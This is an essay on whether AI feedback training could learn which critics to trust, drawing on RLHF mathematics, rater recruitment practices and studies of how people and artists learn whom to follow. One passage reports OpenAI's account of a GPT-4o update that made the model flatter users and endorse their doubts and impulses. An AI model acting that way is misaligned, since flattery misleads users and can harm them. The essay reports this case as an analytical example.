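# Whether AI systems can learn which critics' feedback to trust

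## How does feedback training treat its critics today?

Developers of AI systems rely on human feedback to improve aspects of outputs that no automatic test can mark right or wrong, such as the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, one model learns to predict their choices, and another learns to produce outputs that the first predicts people will prefer. A critic is any person or model whose judgement of an output serves as feedback. A rater is a critic whom a developer recruits to compare or score outputs for training.

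A language model that learns to write poems through RLHF receives thousands of votes in one pool, and the standard method gives a poet's vote the same weight as a passer-by's. Artists seldom tally feedback like this; they consider who it came from. A poet may show a new draft to three people she trusts, two fellow poets and a friend who reads a lot of verse. She knows from earlier drafts that one of the poets has a good ear for metre and little patience with jokes, and she interprets his comments accordingly. She may cut a line that all three dislike even if a roomful of listeners laughs at it.

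Selective trust means giving some critics' judgements more influence than others', for a reason that someone can learn or check. Whether it could improve training depends first on what the standard method does with each critic's vote.

### From votes to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. The model then produced four to nine responses to each prompt, and a rater ranked them; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 paired comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for responses that raters are more likely to choose. In the last step, the reward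 model scored new responses from the policy, the model that writes them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score. The reward model replaces all the raters in this step, so the policy cannot learn anything from their rankings that the reward model failed to learn.

Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, illustrates the situation with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model. A reader can say which one she prefers, and there is no answer key to consult. Turning such choices into numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the chance of preferring one output to another rises with the difference between their scores:

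P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half, which rises towards 1 as the gap d widens.

Take a single pair of poems, A and B, and suppose that a share p of the raters votes for A. Training looks for the gap under which those votes are most probable, which means maximising p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P), with P as above. The derivative of that expression with respect to d is p − P, so the best fit comes exactly where the predicted probability equals the share of votes. Solving P = p for the gap yields

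d = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 70 of 100 raters vote for A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 50 votes it is zero, and at 90 it is about 2.2.

The difference in reward between the two poems depends only on their shares of the vote. Suppose the 100 raters are 10 poets and 90 general readers who don't write poems. Nine of the poets prefer B, and 69 of the general readers prefer A. A gets 70 votes, and its reward is 0.85 higher than B's. If the developer had instead recruited 50 poets and 50 general readers who split in the same proportions, A would have received about 43% of the votes and the difference would have been −0.27, giving B the higher reward. The order reverses because the make-up of the rater pool changed, while each group's preferences stayed the same.

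This formula is exact for one pair whose scores are free to move. A real reward model is a neural network that has to fit tens of thousands of prompts with the same parameters, and because of cost, each comparison often gets only one vote, as most of InstructGPT's did. With one vote, p is either 0 or 1 and the formula has no finite answer. The network's scores still don't grow without limit, largely because other raters voted the other way on similar responses to other prompts. The model therefore pools votes across prompts instead of within a pair.

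The last step of training can also increase a majority's lead. Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy to maximise its reward, r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. For that objective alone, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Say 70 raters in 100 preferred response A, 30 preferred B, and the starting model was equally likely to write either. The ideal policy then writes A and B in a ratio of 7 to 3 when β is 1, and about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1. Actual training only approximates this, but a weak penalty clearly pushes the policy towards almost never writing B.

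### Where selective trust can enter

A developer who wanted the poets to count for more could start by recruiting more of them. Changing who votes changes p, as it did when the number of poets went from 10 to 50, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

The developer could also keep the pool and weight the votes. A trust weight is a number that sets how much one critic's votes influence the learned reward. In the formula, it makes p a weighted share. With 10 poets and 90 general readers, each poet's vote would have to count six times as much as a general reader's to reduce the gap between A and B to zero. People can set the weights by hand, or an algorithm can try to estimate them from the votes.

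A model could also infer for itself how reliable each critic is. InstructGPT's loss function takes in a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, but nothing about the rater, so its reward model cannot learn that one rater is more reliable than another, however long it trains. Some research systems do keep track of who gave each judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses one called jury learning, which models each rater separately and lets its operator decide whose predicted votes should count and how much weight each should get.

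These options differ in who decides which critics to trust. When a firm hires poets, the firm decides, and the model is trained on their feedback with no way to revise that decision. The same is true when someone types weights into a configuration file. A system would resemble the poet with her three readers only if it inferred something about its critics and changed its estimate as evidence came in.

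### What developers say they do

Most of the documented effort goes into recruitment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a grade of 6 for the writing.

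Candidates therefore earned a vote in large part by agreeing with the researchers. On Coyne's reading of its published methods, Anthropic instead chose raters that same year mainly for the sophistication and variety of their written dialogues, and it banned a few who did very poor work but did not filter raters by agreement.

By 2026 firms were advertising for professional artists. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (August 2026) reports that Surge, which supplies human feedback to the leading AI laboratories, has poets and other published writers compare pairs of AI-generated texts, rate them and comment. Contra, a hiring platform for creative work, puts the pay for high-end designers, writers and video editors at roughly $50 to $250 an hour. Figma, which makes design software, has its own designers pick out examples of "great" and "good" work for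 training. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, a Hollywood screenwriter describes spending 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through Mercor, a recruiter for AI companies. Mercor gives an average rate of $105 an hour for the jobs it fills and $50 for a posting aimed at generalists. Higher pay for specialists is evidence of demand for them, but it does not establish that their votes carry more weight in the dataset.

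Recruitment criteria can settle a question of taste before any rating begins. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked applicants in creative fiction for a contract with a major publishing house, sales above 50,000 copies or screenwriting credits on a major platform, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI is hiring a writing specialist to train Grok AI* (February 2026). In its call for poets, the company named the haiku, the sonnet and the villanelle, and told those who publish mainly free verse not to apply. A reward model trained on feedback from the resulting pool could favour metre and rhyme even if no rater had compared formal verse with free verse.

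Nick Heiner, who heads Surge's work on training environments, told Fast Company that one group of experts may do the original work while another reviews it. A firm may then review the reviewers, he said, and someone whose reviews are poor may go back down a level. According to the article, firms can also vary the instructions, the selection criteria and "whose choices are given more or less weight in the results". This is about as close as a current public account comes to confirming that some experts' feedback counts more than others'. But Heiner describes only what a firm may do, and the article gives no weights, no rule for demotion and no comparison of models with and without these measures. Heiner also grants that the outcome depends on the taste of the people who manage the experts, as well as that of the experts.

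Ranking raters does not always affect training. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a repost of a Guardian report, describes how GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, divides its workers into generalist raters and "super raters", who include small groups of highly specialised people. Google says the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. Surge AI used professional writers to judge a public leaderboard of AI writing, choosing those who scored highly on its platform in both writing and evaluating writing. Assessing the two skills separately is sensible, but the leaderboard evaluates models that others have already trained. Surge also claims that casual users reward prose that merely looks impressive, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells expert judgement. The measured gaps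 between experts and general readers need separate treatment.

Outsiders can check little of this. In the jobs CBS News describes, workers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the postings typically don't name the laboratory. Lambert calls the link between raters' instructions and the finished model's behaviour largely unaudited.

### What the published measurements cover

The figures that developers publish mostly measure how often raters agree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), from an early OpenAI project, reports that the researchers agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, when choosing among four options at random would give 25%. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. Another group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed with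 one another about 77% of the time. On these figures, screening did not produce a group that agreed more often, but it may still have worked, because agreement is different from accuracy and OpenAI wanted the test to find people who noticed sensitive content.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on raters in the training groups to 69.6% on raters in the excluded group. So within one screened pool, the choice of raters made only a slight difference. The experiment did not test pools that differ in kind, such as poets and general readers.

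The best-documented recent case is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared some 40,000 pairs of responses. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of languages other than English needed fluency. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from the first response being much better to the second being much better. The team kept the three votes that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those three differed too much, and otherwise averaged them. They took strong disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something.

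Agreement in the finished dataset looks very high, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering, but deleting dissenting votes raises kappa whoever the raters are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the 9,125 pairs in that dataset's published preference set. The two samples are not identical, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much filtering raises kappa. On MultiPref, another collection of real user requests with four votes per pair, *Diverging Preferences* finds a kappa of 0.268 and diverging votes on about 39% of pairs.

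Filtering by agreement is a crude form of trust weighting, with weights of one and zero. If three raters overlook a flaw and two notice it, the rule keeps the three's ratings and drops the other two. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* (2024) went further and removed the annotations of raters whom it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others, a documented instance of the demotion that Surge describes. Such a rule removes careless raters, but it would just as readily remove a lone expert in a pool of amateurs.

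Recruiting specialists may nonetheless have helped. Reward models trained on the NVIDIA data scored 82.4% on one standard test and 73.7% on another, about ten points above the best earlier results. But the dataset was also newer, larger and more varied than its predecessors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the specialists.

A developer who trusts only a few critics also runs short of votes. The writer Gwern Branwen tried the extreme case, a single critic, in 2019 and 2020. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he describes training a reward model for music and poetry on about 7,400 of his own ratings. Samples from the tuned model won 93 of 210 blind comparisons. He suspected that he had too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's tasks had needed up to 60,000. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, so the outcome is little evidence of what one good critic could teach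 a current system, but expert votes remain scarce and expensive. Lambert writes that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away.

The most informative public evidence on unequal weights comes from an accident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and says their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users looked good,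 and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI was weighting whole streams of feedback rather than individual critics, and because several changes were made together, nobody can say how much of the damage the clicks did. Still, this is a developer's own account of giving a large audience too much influence over the reward, and then favouring users' feedback over the concerns of a few experienced critics when deciding to release.

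### Error, knowledge and taste

The testers at OpenAI turned out to have noticed something real, but another critic who disagrees may just be tired or have different preferences. How a developer should handle a split vote depends on the reason for the disagreement.

Critics sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake that they would correct on a second look. Surge AI gives the example of a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. If readers miss such errors at random, more votes or more careful raters will reveal them, but if most readers miss them for the same reason, more votes will only add support for the wrong answer.

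Critics also differ in specialised knowledge. A poet may see that a villanelle is missing one of its refrains, and a pharmacist that a dose is dangerous, where other readers would miss the problem however carefully they looked. It makes sense to give specialists' feedback extra weight, but only on subjects they know about.

When two critics of a poem differ in taste, both may have noticed everything relevant. If one wants strict form and the other wants free verse, no further evidence would show either to be wrong. Assigning trust weights then means choosing whom the model should please. Pooling their feedback is also such a choice, because it favours whichever taste is more common among the raters.

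Coyne addresses the same difficulty by distinguishing the roles a developer can assign to raters. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. High agreement is a reasonable check on raters in the first two roles, but it is unsuitable for raters who represent a population with different preferences, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. He recommends splitting the feedback by subject. For instance, domain experts would judge factual accuracy, a representative sample would judge what is offensive, and the designers would be largely free to decide on style.

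That would help where the subjects can be separated, but in creative work they often cannot be, since a single preference between two poems may rest on a metrical fault, a misread line and a dislike of rhyme all at once. Suppose again that 70 of 100 raters prefer poem A. The other 30 may have clicked carelessly, spotted a broken form that the majority missed, or wanted a different sort of poem. In each case p is 0.7 and the fitted gap is 0.85. A poet could ask her readers for their reasons. NVIDIA had each rater justify the vote in a sentence or two, but Wang and colleagues computed the preference score by averaging the numerical votes, without using the reasons.

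## How do artists learn whose judgement to follow?

The poet gains from trusting some of her three readers more than others only if some people are better judges of drafts and she can find out who they are. The best evidence on who judges well comes from circus performers, while online experiments in which participants made no art provide the best evidence on how people learn whom to follow.

### Who predicts an audience best?

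Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared how well different people in the circus industry predict an audience's response to new acts. He collected videos from performers around the world and recruited 339 professionals to judge them. Of these, 177 were creators, who devise and perform acts, 120 were managers, and 42 did both jobs (Association for Psychological Science, *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*). Another 150 participants had no connection with the circus. Each participant watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and forecast what percentage of the general public would like the video, share it and go to see the act.

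The audience consisted of 13,248 members of the public, or about 130 per act if spread evenly over the 100 videos. Each person watched one randomly selected video and rated it on a seven-point scale. They could then share it by email or on social media, and could give the performers any part of a small cash bonus that they could otherwise keep. Sharing and giving recorded what people did, in addition to how they rated the act.

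Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople overall, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, by the editor of the journal that published the study, reports that laypeople were more accurate than managers on one measure. People who did both jobs were more accurate than managers but less accurate than creators. Creators were not more accurate about their own acts, whose success they overestimated. Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers*, a popular account, says creators were "about twice as accurate" as managers and test audiences in predicting how often people would share a colleague's video. That comparison covers only one of the three outcomes, and "twice as accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing how error was measured.

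Novel acts account for much of the gap. Lee (2016), describing the research for Stanford's business school, reports that managers undervalued acts that broke with circus convention. Some of those acts did badly, but others were among the most successful in the pool. Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so a lack of experience on stage cannot explain their errors. Berg attributes the errors to the managers' job, because people who only evaluate acts compare each new one with what succeeded before, while people who invent acts keep looking for unfamiliar combinations that might work.

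He tested this explanation in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to one of two tasks. One group generated ideas for new products, and the other wrote criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. The people who had generated ideas were more likely to put the best one first. Random assignment makes this better evidence of a cause than the circus comparison. But the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so people could have ranked it first simply because they liked novelty.

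Peers, meaning critics who practise the craft they judge, are more reliable in some roles than in others. The same performer may judge a colleague's act well and her own poorly, and a former performer may judge less well after years of choosing acts for a show. An artist who follows a peer's advice needs to know what that peer does now and whether they have a stake in the work.

The study's main limit is that it treated the audience's response as the right answer. It shows that peers predict audiences well, but not that they are right when audiences disagree with them. A performer who thought an act was superb but correctly expected the public to dislike it had to forecast a low number to score well. When the poet cuts a line that made a roomful of listeners laugh, she is trusting her peers' judgement over the audience's, and Berg did not measure whether peers are right in such cases.

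His participants predicted other people's reactions, whereas raters in RLHF normally choose the response they themselves consider better. A developer who wants to please a general audience (people who use the work but don't practise the craft) could ask peers to predict that audience's reaction instead of giving their own preferences. These predictions would be most useful before the audience has seen the work, because afterwards the developer can use its actual reaction.

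### How consequences change trust

An artist needs to know which of her acquaintances are good judges before their judgement can help her. Researchers have catalogued at least 26 strategies that people use to decide whom to learn from, such as copying the majority or successful people, and have usually treated them as fixed rules. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) proposes that people learn these strategies from reward, the same way they learn which foods taste good.

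Their example is a hunter deciding whether to go after rabbit or deer. The hunter can see how big the rabbit is and how many other people are hunting rabbits. Each of these is a feature with a value, s, and the hunter gives each a weight, w. The expected value of hunting rabbit is

Q = s(rabbit) × w(rabbit) + s(others) × w(others)

The hunter computes the same kind of sum for deer and tends to choose the option with the higher Q, though not every time. The hunt then brings a reward, R, and the hunter adjusts the weight of every feature of the chosen option:

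new w = old w + α × (R − Q) × s

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, scales the adjustment. R − Q is the difference between what happened and what the hunter expected. The features that favoured the hunt gain weight if it went better than expected, lose weight if it went worse, and stay the same if it went exactly as expected.

The same rule could apply to the poet's readers. Suppose s is +1 when a reader likes a poem and −1 when the reader dislikes it, and R is 1 if a magazine accepts the poem and 0 if not. Both readers start with a weight of zero, and α is 0.2. The poet submits a poem that Anna likes and Ben dislikes, and the magazine accepts it. Q was 0, so R − Q is 1, and the weights become 0.2 for Anna and −0.2 for Ben. Ben's negative weight means that the poet has begun to treat his dislike as a good sign. If the readers split the same way over her next poem, Q is 0.4. A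 second acceptance would move the weights to 0.32 and −0.32, and a rejection would move them back to 0.12 and −0.12.

Features that predict the same reward also share the credit for it. If two readers always agree, and their opinions predict what the magazine will take, each ends up with half the weight either would have earned alone. Together they count as one reader, which is sensible because the second adds no information.

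Schultner and colleagues tested the model in six online experiments with 1,941 participants. In one, 285 people chose 50 times between two coloured squares, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw what 100 earlier players had supposedly chosen. Half the participants saw most of these players pick the better square, and the other half saw most pick the worse one. Everyone then chose between two new colours that paid out equally often. On the first of these choices, 92% of those who had seen the majority pick the better square followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen it pick the worse one.

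The same pattern appeared among 244 people who saw other players' average winnings instead of their choices. Another 362 people saw both kinds of information, only one of which predicted reward. At the first test, where the two conflicted, they tended to follow the one that had been useful. The effect also held with four options instead of two. In that version, 73% of the people whose experience had favoured following the majority chose the majority's option in the test, compared with 14% of those whose experience had gone against it.

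Two further experiments tested how general this learning is. In one, 388 people who had done the coloured-squares task estimated how many items were on a screen, saw a stranger's estimate and could revise their own. Those who had found the majority reliable in the earlier task moved further towards the stranger's estimate, with a median shift of 0.36 against 0.27. The last experiment, with 309 people, tested whether people divide credit for a reward between social information and other features. Participants learned less about a colour's value when other people's choices predicted the same reward, as the model implies if people learn about both through one mechanism.

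This is strong evidence that people can learn how much weight to give to others, and that experiencing a few dozen consequences is enough. It is weaker evidence of how an artist learns to trust a particular colleague, because the participants learned about majorities and winnings, not about named individuals, and the "earlier players" were a computer program. Rewards were also immediate and unambiguous, whereas a novelist may wait years to learn whether an editor's advice was good, and may never be sure. Schultner and colleagues point out that a standard extension of the rule can handle delayed rewards, but they did not test it in their experiments. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) also describe timescales as an open question in this line of work.

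The simulations in the 2025 paper cover conditions closer to those of the arts. When the environment changed often, simulated learners gave less weight to others' choices, age and past success, because these had become outdated, and more weight to what was currently working for others. When an option became less rewarding as more people chose it, learners gave less weight to every kind of social information. Artists may face both conditions, since fashions change and an original idea loses value as others copy it. If so, they would have to keep revising whom they trust, though nobody has tested this on artists.

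An artist who follows this rule also learns from whatever the reward measures. A poet who measures success by applause or prizes will come to trust readers who can predict them. Berg found a possible example: creators lost their advantage over managers when their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway. They may have learned the wrong lesson from that success, but overconfidence is another explanation, and Berg did not test the update rule.

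People can often explain their trust as well as act on it. Heyes argues in *Who Knows?* that most rules about whom to copy are scientists' descriptions of simple learning that the animal cannot report. Frog-eating bats, for instance, seemed to copy another bat when their usual food source became less reliable. She attributes this to a weaker association with the old source, not to a judgement about what the other bat knew. She thinks humans sometimes use a conscious rule about who knows best, and can tell it to others. The poet can tell a student what each of her readers judges well. The student can check this, and can use it at once instead of spending years seeing how each reader's advice turns out. With only a number such as 0.32, the student would not know when the advice applies.

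### Reputation as a substitute

A young artist usually has to decide whom to listen to before she has any results of her own. She can look at whom others respect. Their respect is informative if they had some way of recognising skill. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people take that into account.

In one experiment, 269 people in groups of up to ten took a quiz of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. On each question, a player could either answer or press a button marked "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. Nobody found out during the game which answers were right. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in the first 40 questions.

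The experiment had three versions. In one, players who asked for help in the first round saw the others' scores, so the people they copied most tended to be good at the quiz. In the second round, these players could choose to see either how often each person had been copied or random ID numbers. Another version let players choose between the copying counts and the scores. In the control version, players had seen only ID numbers in the first round, so their copying counts did not indicate skill.

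Players who asked for help overwhelmingly preferred scores to copying counts when they could see both, and preferred copying counts to ID numbers when the counts reflected scores. This is what we would expect if people treat prestige as a stand-in for success. The result is less clear for the control, where the counts were worthless. Brand and colleagues report no strong evidence that players preferred these counts to the ID numbers. Converted to a probability, however, their estimate is that a typical player would choose the counts about 83% of the time, with an interval from roughly 45% to 97%. The data are therefore compatible with many players following reputation even when it didn't reflect success.

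Good information did not reliably raise scores either. Players averaged 69.7% and 69.5% in the two informative versions and 66.9% in the control, a difference too uncertain to count as an effect. One reason may be that people rarely copied. Of the 225 who finished, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions, and 68 of those never copied at all. In the informative versions, players who copied more tended to score higher.

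The three best players in the experiment, each with more than 90% correct, happened to be in the control version. Other players copied them only two, three and five times, because nobody in their groups could see how good they were. Reputation can spread knowledge of who is skilled only after somebody has recognised the skill.

A reputation may also count only in the subject where it was earned. In a companion study, members of volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, chose someone to play a bonus quiz round for the group. They picked the member with the highest quiz score over the one with the most respect and influence. Brand and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to where prestige came from, though they say this still needs to be tested in an experiment. But people don't always rely on relevant cues. In a pilot of the online quiz, players used favourite hobbies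 as readily as prestige to decide whom to copy, perhaps because they wanted to follow people with similar interests.

### Recognition by other artists

Other artists may be the first to recognise an artist's skill. Alan Bowness, a former director of the Tate Gallery in London, proposed around 1990 that a modern artist's reputation passes through four circles: artists of the same generation, then critics, then dealers, and finally the public. He based this sequence on his knowledge of art history and his own experience. Harillo Pla (2022), in *The Conditions of Success*, gives examples of artists who spent their own money on work they judged to be good. Matisse pawned his wife's engagement ring to buy a painting by Cézanne, and Degas bought works by Ingres, Delacroix and El Greco until he boasted that he could no longer afford clothes.

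Scholars disagree about the order of the circles. David Galenson put dealers ahead of critics in 2005, and Harillo Pla argues that dealers now come first, followed by critics and the public, while recognition by other artists comes last and is optional. He is writing mainly about economic success, and his argument is theoretical, with no data on careers. He also objects that there is no single public, because different audiences want different things.

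Even if Bowness had the order right, that would not show that artists are better judges. An account of how famous artists rose leaves out those whom fellow artists admired but the world forgot, so it cannot be used to work out how often peers were wrong. Early support from peers could also create the success it seems to predict, if critics and dealers pay attention to artists whom other artists already admire.

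Peers have also missed important work. *Groups, experts and innovation* (Wijnberg and Gemser, 1999) describes how peers selected artists in France before the Impressionists. The Academy, whose members were artists, decided whom to admit and honour, and it did not treat innovation as the most important quality in a painting. The Impressionists gained recognition through a different system, in which critics, dealers and museum curators certified what was new. When the painter Caillebotte died in 1894 and left his Impressionist collection to the state, many professors at the École des Beaux-Arts objected sharply, though the state eventually took more than half of the collection.

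Caillebotte was as much a painter as the professors were, so the advice to "trust your peers" would not have helped a young artist in 1894 choose between them. Like Berg's managers, the members of the Academy had trained as artists but also acted as gatekeepers, which might explain their caution about unfamiliar work. They may equally have understood Impressionism and disliked it, in which case the disagreement was about taste.

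### Feedback in the studio

Artists seem to decide whose judgement to follow partly by watching how a critic approaches their work. In *An Inductive Study Of Feedback Interactions Over The Course Of Creative Projects*, Harrison and Rouse (2015) examined feedback meetings in a modern dance group and in product design. They collected 88 feedback interactions over two years and also held interviews and focus groups, according to a Boston College release, *Assessing feedback interactions in a creative setting* (2015).

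In the meetings that went well, the artists showed unfinished work, and the people giving feedback began by asking what the artists wanted to do and what they had already tried. At some point an artist would admit to being unsure where to go next, and suggestions made after that were more likely to be useful. Many were questions, such as what would happen if the group thought about the piece another way. When people simply told the artists what to do, Harrison said, it "never really led to big changes" in the products.

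This is evidence of which feedback artists use, but it doesn't establish which feedback is right, because a blunt suggestion that the artists ignored may still have been good. It also shows, as the quiz and the coloured squares could not, that a dancer can begin to trust a critic within a single conversation, before any results are known, because the critic's questions reveal whether he has understood the piece. Patti's *This Is Not The Art I Am Looking For* describes another study by Harrison, which found that feedback worked best when the artist asked for it out of curiosity and the critic recognised that it was subjective.

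Cheng and Frens (2022), in *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity*, note that creators run into social and psychological difficulties when they exchange critiques with strangers online. They instead studied fan fiction writers, who exchange feedback in communities that share an interest in the same stories. Seering and Mayol (2019) report that game developers use feedback from peers to improve a design, to learn what kind of experience they have made and to get everyone on a team to agree. A colleague whose comments are useful for one of these aims may not be useful for the others.

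There is little direct evidence about how artists learn whom to trust. The ideal study would follow a group of artists for years, record who advised them and which advice they took, and compare the results. Berg's creators made forecasts but did not choose advisers, and the dancers and designers chose which advice to use, but nobody scored it. The experiments that tracked learning from one choice to the next used quiz questions and coloured squares. It is reasonable to expect artists to learn in a similar way, because the update rule worked for several kinds of information and carried over to a new task, but this is an inference.

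### What a learner would need

On this evidence, a learner must be able to tell its sources apart. The poet can give Anna's opinion more weight and Ben's less only if she knows which of them liked the poem. Instead of a name, she can use a general feature, such as belonging to the majority or having a high score, which also applies to people she has never met. InstructGPT's reward model received neither kind of information about its raters.

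The learner also needs repeated contact with each source, or with others of the same kind. Participants in the first coloured-squares experiment had 50 trials to learn about a single feature. Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset cast roughly 20 to 30 votes each on average. That is little data for learning one person's strengths across many subjects, even with the rater's identity attached to every vote.

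Finally, there has to be a later result that gives some evidence of whether the advice was good. This result is R in the update rule, and without it the weights never change. The circus audience provided it by sharing videos and giving money, and a magazine provides it by accepting a poem. In the usual form of RLHF, the reward comes from the raters' votes, so there is no separate result to show which raters deserved trust.

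## Do experts and general readers disagree enough to change what a model learns?

The example of 10 poets and 90 general readers assumed that the two groups wanted different poems. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how much real experts and general readers disagree about literary prose, and a 2026 revision enlarged the sample of general readers.

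The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. The writers imitated well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Colson Whitehead, in passages of up to 450 words. They worked from a summary of what the passage should contain, 20 samples of the author's prose and notes on the author's style. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same material. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages, three for each of 50 authors, with an AI passage.

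The same 28 writers then judged the pairs, though never their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from the US and the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged them too. Nobody knew which passage came from a person. Readers said either which passage was better written or, with the original author's text alongside, which was closer to that author's style, and they gave reasons. Including a later round on retrained models, the study collected 10,920 judgements.

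On average across the three models, experts chose the AI passage as better written in about 27% of votes, and general readers did so in about 57%. On style, the figures were 29% and 51%. The two groups therefore preferred different writing, and their majorities disagreed on quality.

Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did, with a kappa on quality of 0.41 against 0.08. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, two experts chose the same passage in about 70% of cases and two general readers in about 54%. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Inattention could also lower agreement, and agreement this low makes it hard to tell from the votes alone which general readers are careful. As a group, though, general readers were not choosing at random. In this round, 57% of their 2,850 votes on quality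 went to one side, which would almost never happen with coin flips. A reward model trained on their votes would learn that slight preference even though individual readers were hard to predict.

### How many experts would reverse the result?

Experts preferred GPT-4o's passage to the human one in 19.3% of votes, and general readers did so in 62.1%. If experts cast a share w of all the votes, the AI passage receives

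0.193w + 0.621(1 − w)

Setting this equal to one half gives w = 0.121/0.428, or about 28%. The pooled votes favour GPT-4o's writing below that share and the human's above it. The same calculation gives very different values for the other two models.

| Model | Experts choosing the AI passage | General readers choosing the AI passage | Share of votes experts need to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
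| GPT-4o | 19.3% | 62.1% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3% | 59.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 50.3% | 1% |

Experts disliked Claude's prose much less, so they would need a majority of the votes to overturn the general readers' choice. General readers were split almost evenly over Gemini, so a few experts could change the result, though with such a thin margin the general readers may have had no real preference. The figure for GPT-4o is also rough because it is based on 150 expert votes. Combining the ends of the study's 95% confidence intervals gives a range of 19% to 44%.

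Each pair in this round had three expert judges and 19 general readers, so experts cast about 14% of the votes. When the votes are pooled in those proportions, GPT-4o's passages win about 56% of them, which in the Bradley–Terry model gives GPT-4o's passages a reward 0.25 higher than the human passages. A developer could remove that gap by counting each expert's vote about 2.5 times. In a pool with one expert for every 99 general readers, each expert's vote would have to count about 39 times. A weight that is large enough for one pool can therefore make almost no difference in another, and a developer who sets it by hand needs to know what share of the pool is expert.

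These numbers may not apply directly to RLHF, because its raters normally compare two outputs from a model, whereas these readers compared a model with a person. Experts and general readers might agree more closely about which of two GPT-4o passages is better. But the features that experts criticised, such as clichés and needless explanation, presumably also vary between AI passages, so the same disagreement is likely to appear, although the study did not measure it.

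### What changed after fine-tuning

The experts no longer preferred human writing once the AI was trained differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 living authors from their list and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Readers then compared these models' passages with the human ones in 90 pairs.

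Experts now chose the AI passage as better written in 58% of votes, and general readers in 70%. On style, experts chose it in 74% of votes and general readers in 80%. Experts also agreed with one another about quality more than before, with a kappa of 0.67, while agreement among general readers stayed at 0.12.

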